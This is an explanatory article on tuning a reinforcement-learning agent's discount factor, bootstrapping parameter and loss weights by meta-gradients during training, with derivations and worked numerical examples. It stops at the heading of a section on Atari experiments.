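# Tuning a reinforcement-learning agent's objective by meta-gradients while it trains

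## What a reinforcement-learning agent is trained to maximise, and which settings shape it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that later actions bring in more reward. The algorithm does this by reducing a loss, a formula with adjustable settings, such as how heavily to count delayed rewards and how far to rely on the agent's own forecasts. Engineers usually choose these settings before training and keep them fixed. Meta-gradient methods use a second learning process to change the settings while the agent trains, based on how each setting affects the agent's performance after an update. Some of the settings determine which behaviour counts as best, so the second process can change what the agent learns to do as well as how quickly it learns.

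### Rewards, returns and the discount factor

At each time step t, the agent observes the state Sₜ of its environment (in an Atari game, typically the last few screens) and takes an action Aₜ. The environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state. The agent's policy, π(A|S), gives the probability of each action in each state. In current agents, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's weights are the agent parameters, θ.

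A single reward is a poor guide to how well the agent is doing, because an action may pay off only much later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which every step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The value function v(S) is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts in state S and follows its current policy.

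Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two purposes of the discount factor, γ. It keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, and it gives more weight to early rewards, which encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value 1−γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

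A small example shows how much the discount factor γ matters. An agent can collect a reward of 1 now, or pass it up and collect a reward of 2 ten steps later. The early reward contributes 1 to the return and the late one contributes 2γ¹⁰. At γ = 0.99 the late reward contributes about 1.81, so the best policy is to wait. At γ = 0.9 it contributes about 0.70, so the best policy is to take the early reward. The best choice changes where 2γ¹⁰ = 1, at γ = 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933. Even if agents trained with these two discount factors both know the environment and its rewards perfectly, they behave differently because they maximise different returns.

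A common rule of thumb puts the agent's horizon at roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ², … This gives 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995, so a change in the third decimal place of γ is a large one. A reward 200 steps away keeps 13% of its value at 0.99 and 37% at 0.995. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and carry about 37% of the total weight in both cases.

### Bootstrapping

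The full return has a practical drawback. The agent must wait for the rewards to arrive, and by then hundreds of chance events may have influenced the total. Most algorithms therefore cut the sum short and fill in the rest with the agent's own value estimate, a device that goes by the name of bootstrapping. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that made the return itself a target for tuning, set out the two usual forms. The n-step return counts n real rewards and then adds the estimate for the state the agent has reached:

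Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿv(Sₜ₊ₙ)

The λ-return blends n-step returns of every length. The one-step return gets weight 1−λ, the two-step return (1−λ)λ, the three-step return (1−λ)λ², and so on; at λ = 0.8 these come to 20%, 16% and 12.8%. The same quantity has a recursive form, which is easier to compute. Writing Gₜ for the λ-return this time,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ[(1−λ)v(Sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

The bootstrapping parameter λ controls how much the training target relies on value estimates. At λ = 0 the target is one real reward plus an estimate of the return that follows, while at λ = 1 it is the full discounted return, with no estimate. The choice of λ therefore trades bias against variance, because a low λ exposes the target to errors in the value estimates and a high λ exposes it to random variation along the trajectory.

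In the two-reward problem, an agent that waits receives no reward for nine steps. With λ = 0, the first time it gets the reward of 2, it corrects only its estimate for the state just before that reward, and the information spreads back to the original choice gradually over repeated attempts. With λ = 1, the first success immediately updates the estimate for the original choice, but the update also reflects any chance events in between.

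### The actor-critic loss

Many agents, including nearly all those that researchers have tuned by meta-gradients, are actor-critic agents. The actor is the policy. The critic is the part that estimates future discounted reward, in other words v. The two often share most of one network, and a single loss trains both. For one time step, leaving out the corrections that large systems need, the loss of the standard algorithm A2C (advantage actor-critic) is

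L(θ) = −(G − v(S)) log π(A|S) + (b/2)(G − v(S))² − c H(π(·|S))

where G is an n-step return or a λ-return.

The first term, the policy term, uses the advantage G − v(S), which measures how much the return exceeded the critic's prediction. If the advantage is positive, reducing the loss makes the action A more likely in that state; if it is negative, less likely. The algorithm treats the advantage as a fixed number here, so that this term is reduced by changing the policy and not by shifting the critic's prediction. The value term, with weight b, is the squared error of that prediction. The entropy term, with weight c, rewards randomness in the policy. The entropy H is highest when all actions are equally likely, and the bonus stops the policy from settling on one action too early. In their Atari experiments, Xu and colleagues used weights of 0.5 for the value term and 0.01 for the entropy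 term, both taken from an earlier agent.

The return G appears in both the policy term and the value term, so changing γ or λ alters both what the critic learns to predict and the standard by which the actor improves.

These ingredients are still commonly used. For example, *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) trains the critic of a popular actor-critic method on λ-returns that include an entropy bonus at every state the agent visits.

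### Settings that change the best policy, and settings that change the learning

Some settings would affect an agent's behaviour even if it had perfect value estimates and unlimited experience. The discount factor is one, as the two-reward problem shows, and the terms of the reward are another. Adding a bonus of 1 to the early reward raises it to 2, which is more than the later reward's discounted value of 1.81 at γ = 0.99, so the best policy is to take the early reward instead of waiting.

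The entropy weight belongs with them. With an entropy bonus the best policy no longer picks the top action every time. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the standard result: the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/c), where Q is the expected return after that action and c the entropy weight. If the choice between 1 now and 2 later is the only one the agent ever makes, then at γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01 the best policy waits practically always. At c = 1 it waits only about 69% of the time. (What counts is the entropy weight relative to the weight on the policy term, so scaling the policy term up has the same effect as scaling the entropy term down.)

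Other settings would make no difference to this ideal agent. If v is exactly right for the current policy, all n-step returns and any blend of them have the same expected value, so changing λ does not change that value. The step size, which sets how far each update moves θ, and the weight on the value term affect how quickly and reliably the agent reaches the best policy, but not which policy is best.

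With neural networks and limited data, the distinction between settings that define the objective and settings that aid learning blurs in both directions. Xu and colleagues point to earlier findings that a γ below 1 often gives better results even on problems that clearly call for long-sightedness, especially early in training. Many algorithms converge faster with a lower discount factor, and in practice it can help to start at γ = 0 and raise it gradually once the agent has made some progress. Used this way, γ aids learning, but it still changes which policy is best. A fall in γ during training may therefore temporarily help the agent learn long-sighted behaviour, or it may leave the agent short-sighted.

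Conversely, λ and the step size can determine which policy an agent ends up with. When λ is low, a critic with systematic errors steers the actor towards actions it overvalues, and too large a step size can stop learning. The distinction is still useful because it separates changes that would matter even to a perfect learner from those that wouldn't.

### One lifetime or many

The settings that an algorithm may change during training are the meta-parameters, η. The ordinary training of θ is the inner loop, and it minimises an inner loss that depends on η. An outer loop around it changes η and evaluates the updated agent with an outer loss, whose own settings stay fixed. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two loops to describe the whole field of meta-reinforcement learning, in which some part of the learning algorithm is itself learned.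 A lifetime is one agent's full training run, starting from random weights, and it usually contains many episodes, such as single games.

Methods in the field differ in how many lifetimes the outer loop learns from. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes single-lifetime from multi-lifetime methods. Single-lifetime methods adjust settings such as the discount factor, an added reward or an auxiliary loss while one agent learns one task. This self-tuning cannot draw on a family of related tasks, so according to Beck and colleagues, any gain must come from transfer within the agent's single lifetime or from adaptation to current training conditions.

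Multi-lifetime methods look for a learning rule that can train new agents. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) is an early and ambitious example. It replaced the hand-written update with a neural network that takes an agent's recent experience and outputs targets for its policy and for a vector of predictions, without specifying what the predictions should mean. Many agents learned in parallel under this shared rule, in small grid worlds and simple chains of states with delayed rewards, and the outer loop averaged its corrections to the rule over all their lifetimes. The predictions came to encode something close to a value function, and the finished rule could train agents to a respectable level on Atari games, which had not been used to develop it.

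In the same line of work, *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a rule discovered on 57 Atari games and then applied unchanged to two other families of game environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A second version, discovered on 103 environments, was also tested on games outside its training set, such as NetHack. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best existing algorithms, and they improved as the training environments grew in number and variety.

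In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have hardly compared the ways of obtaining learned algorithms, although the area is growing. The number of lifetimes matters in practice for oversight. A multi-lifetime search produces a finished rule, which engineers can freeze and test on new agents before they rely on it. Self-tuning produces no such rule, because the settings change while the agent trains and the way they change is specific to that run.

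### From step sizes to returns

Self-tuning algorithms predate deep learning. Sutton's *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (1992) introduced IDBD, an algorithm for a linear predictor with a separate step size for each input. IDBD adjusts these step sizes by gradient descent. Sutton interpreted it as an incremental form of cross-validation, in which the predictor updates its weights on the examples so far and the error on the next example shows whether larger or smaller steps would have worked better. On tasks that drift over time, the predictor performed better with IDBD than with ordinary fixed step sizes, and IDBD found the optimal step sizes.

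*Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) describes a simplified relative of IDBD that takes the dot product of the last two gradients of the loss and changes the step size in proportion to it. The step size grows if the two gradients point the same way, because the last step was too small, and shrinks if they point in opposite directions, because the last step overshot. IDBD and Schraudolph's 1999 extension of it to non-linear models also track how step sizes from further back have affected the current weights.

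Young, Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Metatrace Actor-Critic*, extended the idea to actor-critic agents that learn from each step as it happens. Their algorithm, Metatrace, can tune one step size for the whole agent, one for each weight, or a mixture in which each weight has its own correction to a global value. They first tested it on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Without tuning, results depended heavily on the initial step size, and the agent learned nothing with the largest one they tried. Tuning a single step size brought the learning curves from different starting values much closer together.

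A harder variant of the problem had input features that flipped sign at random and 32 more features of pure noise. The mixed version did best on this variant in the long run, because it could shrink the step sizes for useless inputs and keep the others large.

Results were more mixed on five Atari games, each tested with three initial step sizes and five runs per step size. In Space Invaders, tuning from any of the three initial step sizes beat the best untuned one, and in Seaquest tuning from two of the three did. In Asterix, tuning mainly sped up early learning. In Freeway, the agent learned nothing with or without tuning. In Beam Rider, tuning slowed learning, and Young and colleagues suspect that the game gives the tuning so little signal at the start that the step sizes drift with the noise.

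Young and colleagues suggested that the bootstrapping parameter λ and the entropy weight could be tuned in the same way. In the same year, Xu and colleagues credited Sutton with the principle of online cross-validation but noted that he had applied it only to the step sizes of linear, supervised learners. They applied it to λ and the discount factor γ in a deep reinforcement-learning agent, within a single lifetime. The outer loop was now tuning γ, which affects which policy is best.

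## How a meta-gradient update works

To decide whether the outer loop should raise or lower γ, Xu and colleagues let the agent make one ordinary update, then measure the updated agent on later experience. They calculate how that measurement would have changed if γ had been slightly different during the update. This avoids doing a full training run for each candidate value of γ.

### From the inner update to the meta-gradient

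Let τ be a stretch of experience, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The inner loop uses it to change the agent parameters:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

The update function f is the change the learning algorithm adds to the weights. For plain gradient descent on an inner loss L with step size α, f = −α ∂L(τ, θ, η)/∂θ. The update depends on the meta-parameters η through the loss. For example, the discount factor γ is part of the return, so a different γ would have produced different new weights.

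The outer loop then computes an outer loss L′(τ′, θ′, η′) on a later sample τ′, with the settings η′ held fixed. If η′ changed along with η, the outer loop could lower its loss by choosing settings that make the loss easier to minimize. At γ = 0, for instance, a critic only has to predict the next reward, so its errors may shrink even though the agent has learned nothing new. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing an η′ that is a good proxy for the agent's true objective.

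Since η affects the outer loss only through the new weights θ′, the chain rule gives

dL′/dη = (∂L′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη)

The meta-gradient, dL′/dη, is the product of two factors. The first is an ordinary gradient with one entry per weight. The second has one column per meta-parameter, which shows how much each updated weight would change if that meta-parameter were slightly larger. Multiplying them gives one number per meta-parameter, however large the network. The outer loop then takes a gradient step, η ← η − β dL′/dη, with step size β.

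The update raises a meta-parameter such as γ if a higher value would have moved the weights in a direction that lowers the outer loss, and reduces it if a higher value would have moved them in a direction that raises the loss. In the special case where η is the step size α, ∂f/∂η is minus the inner gradient, so the rule compares two successive gradients, as the simplified relative of IDBD does.

A correction computed from one update takes effect only at the next, so the method relies on conditions changing little in between. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) avoids this delay. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and the outer loop tunes a coefficient that controls how strongly an actor follows the critic's estimates and how closely it sticks to the recorded behaviour. The algorithm makes a trial update, corrects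 the coefficient, and then applies the real update.

### What earlier updates contribute

The derivation so far takes the starting weights θ as given, but earlier updates produced them, and those updates also depended on η. If η has been constant throughout, differentiating the inner update gives a recursion:

dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ) dθ/dη + ∂f/∂η

where I is the identity matrix. The last term is the direct effect of η on the latest update. The first term carries forward its effect on all earlier updates. It also allows for the fact that the latest update would itself have been different if it had started from different weights. IDBD used a simplified form of this recursion, with a single number for each weight.

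The difficulty is ∂f/∂θ, a square matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues replace the recursion with a decaying trace, z, as an approximation to dθ/dη:

z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η

A single number μ between 0 and 1 thus replaces the whole matrix I + ∂f/∂θ. An effect from k updates ago keeps a weight of μᵏ, so at μ = 0.9 an effect from ten updates ago counts for about 35%. The decay also has a second purpose. The recursion assumes a constant η, but in practice η changes during training, so older terms describe settings that the agent no longer uses. With the trace, the outer step becomes

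η ← η − β (∂L′/∂θ′) z′

At μ = 0, only the latest update counts. Xu and colleagues used this setting in their Atari runs, with β = 0.001, and changed η at every agent update. ∂f/∂η is the exact derivative for a single update from given weights, so the only approximation is ignoring the other updates. The outer loop does not account for how the current γ will affect the agent ten updates later.

The one-step version is also much simpler to compute. As Liu and colleagues write it, it needs only a mixed derivative of the inner objective, taken once with respect to η and once with respect to θ. Their exact formula for several updates also contains products of Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives with respect to θ.

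Researchers still use the one-step version. Cho and colleagues hold the starting weights fixed in the same way, and so does *AMFT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning language models that adjusts the balance between imitating example solutions and reinforcement learning. According to *AMFT*, the approximation is most reliable when the inner steps are small and the loss is smooth. The one-step version misses any setting that lowers the validation score now but raises it several updates later. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) found in *One Step at a Time* that looking further ahead helps on average but makes the estimate noisier.

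Exact derivatives over many updates have also become easier to compute. Software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, without writing out the Hessian. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to organise the calculation. Forward-mode differentiation carries the columns of dθ/dη along during training. The computation it needs grows with the number of meta-parameters, so it suits a handful of settings such as γ and λ. (*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) classes the early step-size methods as forward-mode.) Reverse-mode differentiation works backwards from the outer loss and can handle millions of meta-parameters. However, it must store intermediate results, so in a standard implementation its memory use grows in proportion to the number of updates it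 covers. By combining the two modes, Kemaev and colleagues cut memory use by more than a factor of ten and running time by up to 25%, without approximating the derivative. The size of the matrix is therefore a weaker reason for choosing μ = 0 than it was in 2018.

Even the one-step version slows the agent down. In Xu and colleagues' Atari experiments, meta-gradients cut its speed from 20,000 environment steps per second to about 13,000. The method needed no formulas derived by hand, because standard software can differentiate through the update once engineers have rewritten its code to let derivatives pass through.

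### Value prediction, with numbers

The simplest application has a critic and no actor. The inner loss is the squared error (G − v(S))², where G is the λ-return under the current γ and λ. With the factor of 2 from the square absorbed into the step size, the update and its derivative are

f = α(G − v(S)) ∂v(S)/∂θ

∂f/∂η = α (∂G/∂η) ∂v(S)/∂θ

The algorithm treats G as a constant when it differentiates with respect to θ, even though G may contain value estimates. The outer loss is (G′ − v(S′))², where S′ is the first state of τ′ and G′ is its return under the fixed settings γ′ and λ′. For prediction, Xu and colleagues suggest setting both to 1, which gives an undiscounted return without bootstrapping. They add that γ′ could even set a longer horizon than the original problem does, perhaps spanning many episodes.

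Suppose a state is always followed by two rewards of 1, and then the episode ends. The value estimate for the state is θ itself, which starts at 0. The step size is 0.5, the inner loop uses γ = 0.5 without bootstrapping, and the outer loss uses γ′ = 1.

The inner target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the estimate moves halfway there, to θ′ = 0.75. A small increase in γ would raise the target by the same amount and θ′ by half as much, so dθ′/dγ = 0.5. On the second sample, the undiscounted return is 2, so the error is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The meta-gradient is −2 × 1.25 × 0.5 = −1.25. With a meta step size of β = 0.1, γ rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

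If the estimate starts at θ = 3 and everything else is unchanged, the inner target is still 1.5 and the estimate falls to θ′ = 2.25. This is above the undiscounted return of 2, so the outer error is −0.25 and the meta-gradient is −2 × (−0.25) × 0.5 = +0.25. This time γ falls to 0.475.

The outer loss used γ′ = 1 in both cases, yet γ moved in opposite directions. This is because the outer loop adjusts γ to make the next update as good as possible, and the best γ need not equal γ′. Here the new estimate is θ′ = θ/2 + (1 + γ)/2, which equals 2 exactly when γ = 3 − θ. Starting from θ = 3, the best setting is γ = 0, even though the outer loss has no discounting, because a completely myopic target corrects the overestimate fastest. Starting from θ = 0, the formula gives γ = 3, so the best permitted value is the upper limit of 1. This value is best because the estimate is too low and a higher target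 raises it faster, and it equals γ′ only by coincidence.

The fall in γ is brief in this example. If both loops keep running from θ = 3, γ is back above 0.5 after three updates and then climbs towards 1. The critic's targets are below 2 as long as γ is below 1, so once the initial overestimate is gone, the outer loss pushes γ up. In a deep agent, the estimates keep changing as the policy changes, so γ is not similarly guaranteed to end up at γ′.

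### Actor-critic agents

For an actor-critic agent whose η consists of γ and λ, the derivative of the update has a policy part and a value part:

∂f/∂η = α (∂G/∂η) [∂log π(A|S)/∂θ + b ∂v(S)/∂θ]

where b is the weight on the value term. The entropy term drops out because it contains no return. For the outer loss, Xu and colleagues keep only a policy term:

L′ = −(G′ − v(S′)) log π(A′|S′)

π is the updated policy, and the algorithm again treats the advantage G′ − v(S′) as a fixed number. Xu and colleagues print the gradient of this term without the minus sign, as a direction of ascent. The minus sign is needed because η moves down the gradient of the outer loss, and Bonnet and colleagues include it. The policy term also lets the method use the rewards only as numbers, without differentiating through the game itself.

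Suppose the agent takes the same action in two similar states, one in each sample, and the rewards ahead are positive. A higher γ would have raised the return G in the first sample, so the inner update would have made the action more likely. The meta-gradient raises γ if the action turns out better than the critic predicted in the second sample, and lowers γ if it turns out worse. In practice, the outer loop adds up these effects over many time steps and trajectories.

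The value part of the derivative matters here only because the actor and critic share weights. If they were separate networks, this outer loss would not depend on the critic's weights, so at μ = 0 the value part would contribute nothing. Changing γ would still alter the critic's predictions, and through them the actor's later updates, but a one-step meta-gradient does not capture this indirect effect.

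The method also works for loss weights, and Bonnet and colleagues tune the weights on the value and entropy terms along with γ and λ. For a loss weight, ∂f/∂η is −α times the gradient of the corresponding term. The outer loop therefore raises the weight if a step that reduces that term also reduces the outer loss.

### Why the second sample should be separate

If the outer loop tested the agent on the same experience it had just learned from, it would favour settings that fit the chance events in that experience. A variant of the earlier example shows this. The first reward is still 1, but the second is now 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the true undiscounted value is still 2. The estimate is already correct at θ = 2. The discount γ is 0.5, and the step size is again 0.5.

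If the second reward is 2, the inner target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the estimate does not change. Because the reward is larger, dθ′/dγ is now 1. The undiscounted return on the same sample is 3, which gives an error of 1 and a meta-gradient of −2. If the second reward is 0, γ has no effect on the target and the meta-gradient is 0. The average over the two cases is −1, so γ tends to rise. If the error is instead measured on an independent second sample, the return averages 2 regardless of the first sample, and the average meta-gradient is 0.

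Testing on the same sample pushes γ upward, which makes the estimates worse. At γ = 0.5, the updated estimate is 2 or 1.5, depending on the second reward, and its average squared error relative to the true value is 0.125. At γ = 1, the estimate is 2.5 or 1.5, and the average squared error doubles to 0.25.

Xu and colleagues raise this objection to a method, published the same year, that learns an added reward using the same samples for both steps. They avoid the problem without collecting extra data by training the agent on one batch, testing the result on a second, and then swapping the batches' roles. Cho and colleagues draw a second batch independently from their recorded data, while Bonnet and colleagues collect new experience with the updated agent.

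A separate sample must also be representative. In *AMFT*, the outer loop measures performance on a validation set, and a small or unrepresentative set can lead to a poor balance between imitation and reinforcement learning. Using a separate sample also doesn't remove every error, since the estimated meta-gradient can still be biased for other reasons, as Liu and colleagues show.

### Keeping the settings in range

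A gradient step could push γ above 1, where distant rewards count for more than immediate ones, or below 0, where the signs of successive rewards alternate. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues let the outer loop adjust an unrestricted number x and compute γ from it with the sigmoid function:

γ = σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Whatever the value of x, γ stays between 0 and 1. They treat λ in the same way.

The sigmoid also changes the size of the steps. The chain rule adds a factor of dγ/dx = γ(1 − γ), which is 0.25 at γ = 0.5 but only about 0.005 at γ = 0.995. In the first numerical example, γ would rise to about 0.508 instead of 0.625. The steps become very small near 1, where small differences in γ matter most. Moving γ from 0.995 to 0.99, which halves the horizon, means lowering x from 5.29 to 4.60. The outer optimiser in the Atari runs was Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the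 gradients. At β = 0.001, Adam moves x by roughly 0.001 per update when the gradients consistently point the same way, so the change would take about 700 updates.

Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, apply a sigmoid to all their meta-parameters. They typically start each x at 4.6, where σ(x) = 0.99, so that the inner loss begins almost identical to the outer loss. For a loss weight, they multiply the sigmoid by that term's weight in the outer loss. The outer loop can therefore shrink the weight almost to zero but cannot raise it above its value in the outer loss. It can still increase a term's relative influence by shrinking the other weights.

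These limits exclude invalid values, but they don't keep γ close to γ′. An agent whose outer loss uses γ′ = 0.995 can still end up with a γ close to 0.

### Settings that meta-gradients cannot tune

The method needs a useful derivative of the update with respect to each setting it tunes. The number of steps n in an n-step return has none, because it is a whole number. The λ-return avoids this problem because it changes smoothly with λ. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) points out that the method also cannot tune the choice of optimiser or activation function (the non-linear function inside each unit of the network).

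Some numerical settings also cause problems. Xu's and Zahavy's groups both built on IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the agent collect experience in parallel. By the time the learner uses this experience, its policy has usually changed a little. V-trace corrects for this by weighting the data by the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and it caps this ratio to limit noise. A small change in the cap has no effect when the ratio is below it, so the derivative with respect to the cap is zero there, but it jumps to a different value once the ratio exceeds the cap.

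Zahavy and colleagues replaced the capped ratio with an adjustable mixture of the capped and uncapped ratios, which has a smooth derivative with respect to the mixing proportion. Their best agent, which tuned this proportion, reached a median human-normalised score of 364% across 57 Atari games (0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score). A version that also tuned the cap reached 301%. They suggest the cap's abrupt derivative may be the reason.

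The derivative ∂f/∂η takes the experience τ as given, so it is also zero for a setting, even a smooth one, that affects only which experience the agent collects, such as how often it tries a random action. Engineers can tune such settings with population-based training, which needs no derivatives. It runs many agents in parallel and copies settings from the more successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that this multiplies the computing time by the size of the population, which was 24 in the original IMPALA work.

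## Tuning the discount factor and the bootstrapping parameter

In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found the discount factor γ to be the most effective meta-parameter, and they tuned it both alone and together with λ in their full test on Atari games. Agents often learn better when γ is lower than γ′, the discount factor that the designer wants and the outer loss uses, so tuning γ can work better than fixing it at γ′.

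### Why a lower discount factor can help

Part of the reason is noise. If every reward includes independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the full return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.9. An agent that trains at 0.9 therefore needs far fewer samples to estimate its returns to a given precision, although it is estimating a different quantity.

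Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more exact account. A regulariser is a penalty that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of a small data set. They prove that for several common ways of training a critic, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding such a penalty. Take the one-step case (λ = 0), and let γ′ be the discount factor the designer cares about. The critic's error at the lower γ, multiplied by γ′/γ, is

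(γ′/γ)[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ)] = (γ′/γ)Rₜ₊₁ + γ′v(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ) − ((γ′−γ)/γ)v(Sₜ)

Apart from the last term, the right-hand side is an ordinary error at γ′ with the rewards scaled up. The last term produces the same update as a penalty κv(Sₜ)² with κ = (γ′−γ)/(2γ). So training at γ = 0.9 gives the same sequence of weights as training at γ′ = 0.99 with rewards 10% larger, a step size about 9% smaller and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared value estimate. At γ = 0.5, with γ′ still at 0.99, the penalty coefficient is 0.49.

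The penalty pulls value estimates towards zero, which limits the damage from a few lucky rewards. It applies to a state each time that state appears in the data, so it has little effect on rarely visited states. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low γ to help most when the data cover the states evenly, and their experiments on 1,000 random grid worlds supported this. A low γ also helped more when data were scarce, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment, so that a short record represented the environment poorly. An ordinary penalty on the critic's weights worked about as well in these grid worlds, without any change to γ.

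They then trained a standard actor-critic algorithm, TD3, on simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored the finished policies on undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 did best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did best with fewer. The agents thus collected more total reward when they were trained to undervalue later reward. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) similarly reports that TD3 failed on one task once γ exceeded 0.99, even though the task had a finite horizon.

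A low γ has another benefit for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counts the policies that could be optimal for a given reward function across all the ways the environment might behave. At γ = 0, the environment's behaviour doesn't affect which policy is best, so there is only one (barring ties). The number grows gradually with γ, and so does the risk that the agent picks a policy that exploits a mistake in its model.

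A low γ still changes what the critic learns. Amit and colleagues prove that a short-sighted critic is exactly equivalent to a long-sighted critic with a penalty. Even with unlimited data, a critic with one entry per state converges to the short-sighted values.

### Why the best value changes during training

If a low γ compensates for scarce data, the best γ should rise as the agent gathers experience. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst, 2015) tested a hand-written schedule that raises γ in DQN, an agent that learns the value of each action with a deep network. The schedule reduced 1−γ by 2% every 250,000 steps, until γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps. This implies that γ started at about 0.95 and that the horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100.

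After 20 million steps, the schedule had raised the average score on four of five Atari games. On Q*bert the average rose from 7,960 to 13,031. On Seaquest it rose from 4,072 to 6,095, but the runs varied widely. Two of the five scored above 11,000, and the other three scored below every run with a fixed γ. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low discount factor reduces exploration and can leave an agent stuck in a mediocre strategy.

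Much of the advantage was temporary. After 50 million steps, the schedule led on only three of six games, and its lead on Q*bert had shrunk from 64% to 8%. When they let γ keep rising well past 0.99, the critic greatly overestimated values and scores collapsed. They concluded that researchers should look for an automatic way to adapt γ during training.

The best value also depends on the task. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents without neural networks to collect 40 rewards in a grid. A horizon of about 16 steps worked best when the rewards were tightly clustered, and about 32 steps when they were more spread out. In a task with a large, time-limited reward in one of four rooms, a horizon of about 128 steps worked best.

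Samiei and colleagues avoided choosing a single γ. They trained a separate critic for each of several discount factors and had a small gating network weight the critics in each state, using an undiscounted prediction error. On a sequence of three tasks, the agent adapted well to each switch, although on the last task the gate gave more weight to unsuitable discount factors in five seeds. Such an agent already has long-horizon estimates when the task changes, whereas an agent that tunes a single γ must relearn its values as γ changes. Samiei and colleagues left a comparison with other adaptive methods to future work.

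### Earlier ways to adapt λ

Researchers tried to automate the choice of λ before meta-gradients were applied to returns. Kearns and Singh showed in 2000 that, in a simplified setting, choosing a new λ for each phase of learning beat any fixed value. White and White (2016), in *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning*, found that most methods for adapting λ needed a model of the environment or a complete batch of data. They proposed one that works step by step as the agent learns.

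Their method, λ-greedy, sets a separate λ for each state. Let e be the error of the current value estimate for the next state, and let σ² be the variance of the full return from there. The expected squared error of the training target, apart from terms that do not depend on λ, is

(1−λ)²e² + λ²σ²

and it is smallest at λ = e²/(e² + σ²). With e = 1 and σ² = 3, for example, the best λ is 0.25, where the squared error is 0.75, compared with 1 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = 1. The agent does not know e or σ², so λ-greedy learns both alongside the value estimates. The formula is greedy in that it assumes λ = 1 at all later steps.

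White and White tested λ-greedy on rings of 10 to 50 states. It was consistently the best method when given the exact error and variance. With learned estimates it did somewhat worse but still worked across the settings, while each fixed λ did well in some and badly in others. When two states looked identical to the agent, so that no single estimate could be right for both, λ-greedy set λ higher in those states.

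λ is harder to adapt than a step size because, when the critic cannot represent the true values exactly, λ affects which estimates it converges to, whereas the step size affects only how it converges. The critic still has definite estimates to converge to if λ varies only from state to state, but not if λ changes over time, as it does in self-tuning.

The meta-gradient needs no formula for bias or variance, and the same calculation covers γ.

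### Two small prediction problems

Xu and colleagues first tried their method on two artificial chains of states, with a critic and no actor. Each state had its own γ or λ, and the outer loss was the squared error against the undiscounted return (γ′ = λ′ = 1).

The chain for γ has ten steps. Odd-numbered "signal" states give a reward of 0.1, and even-numbered "noise" states give a random reward with mean 0 and variance 1. The true undiscounted value of the starting state is therefore 0.5, but a single observed return has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The outer loop learned a high γ in the signal states and a low γ in the noise states, which cuts the return short where noise would otherwise enter.

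A low γ in a noise state also removes the signal that comes later. If γ fell to 0 there, the average target for the first state would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. The outer loop still produced biased, shorter-sighted targets, even though its own loss had no discounting.

The chain for λ has nine steps and alternates between a bottleneck state and a random choice among several states that the critic cannot tell apart. On entering one of these states, the agent receives a reward specific to that state, and on leaving it loses the same amount. If it gains 2 on entering, it will lose 2 on leaving, but the critic predicts only the average loss. A target that bootstraps from this prediction would include the 2 but not the loss that cancels it. In these states the outer loop learned a high λ, so the target continued to the next real reward. At the bottleneck, where the critic's estimates are accurate,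 it learned a low λ. White and White's formula tends to give the same pattern.

### The Atari test

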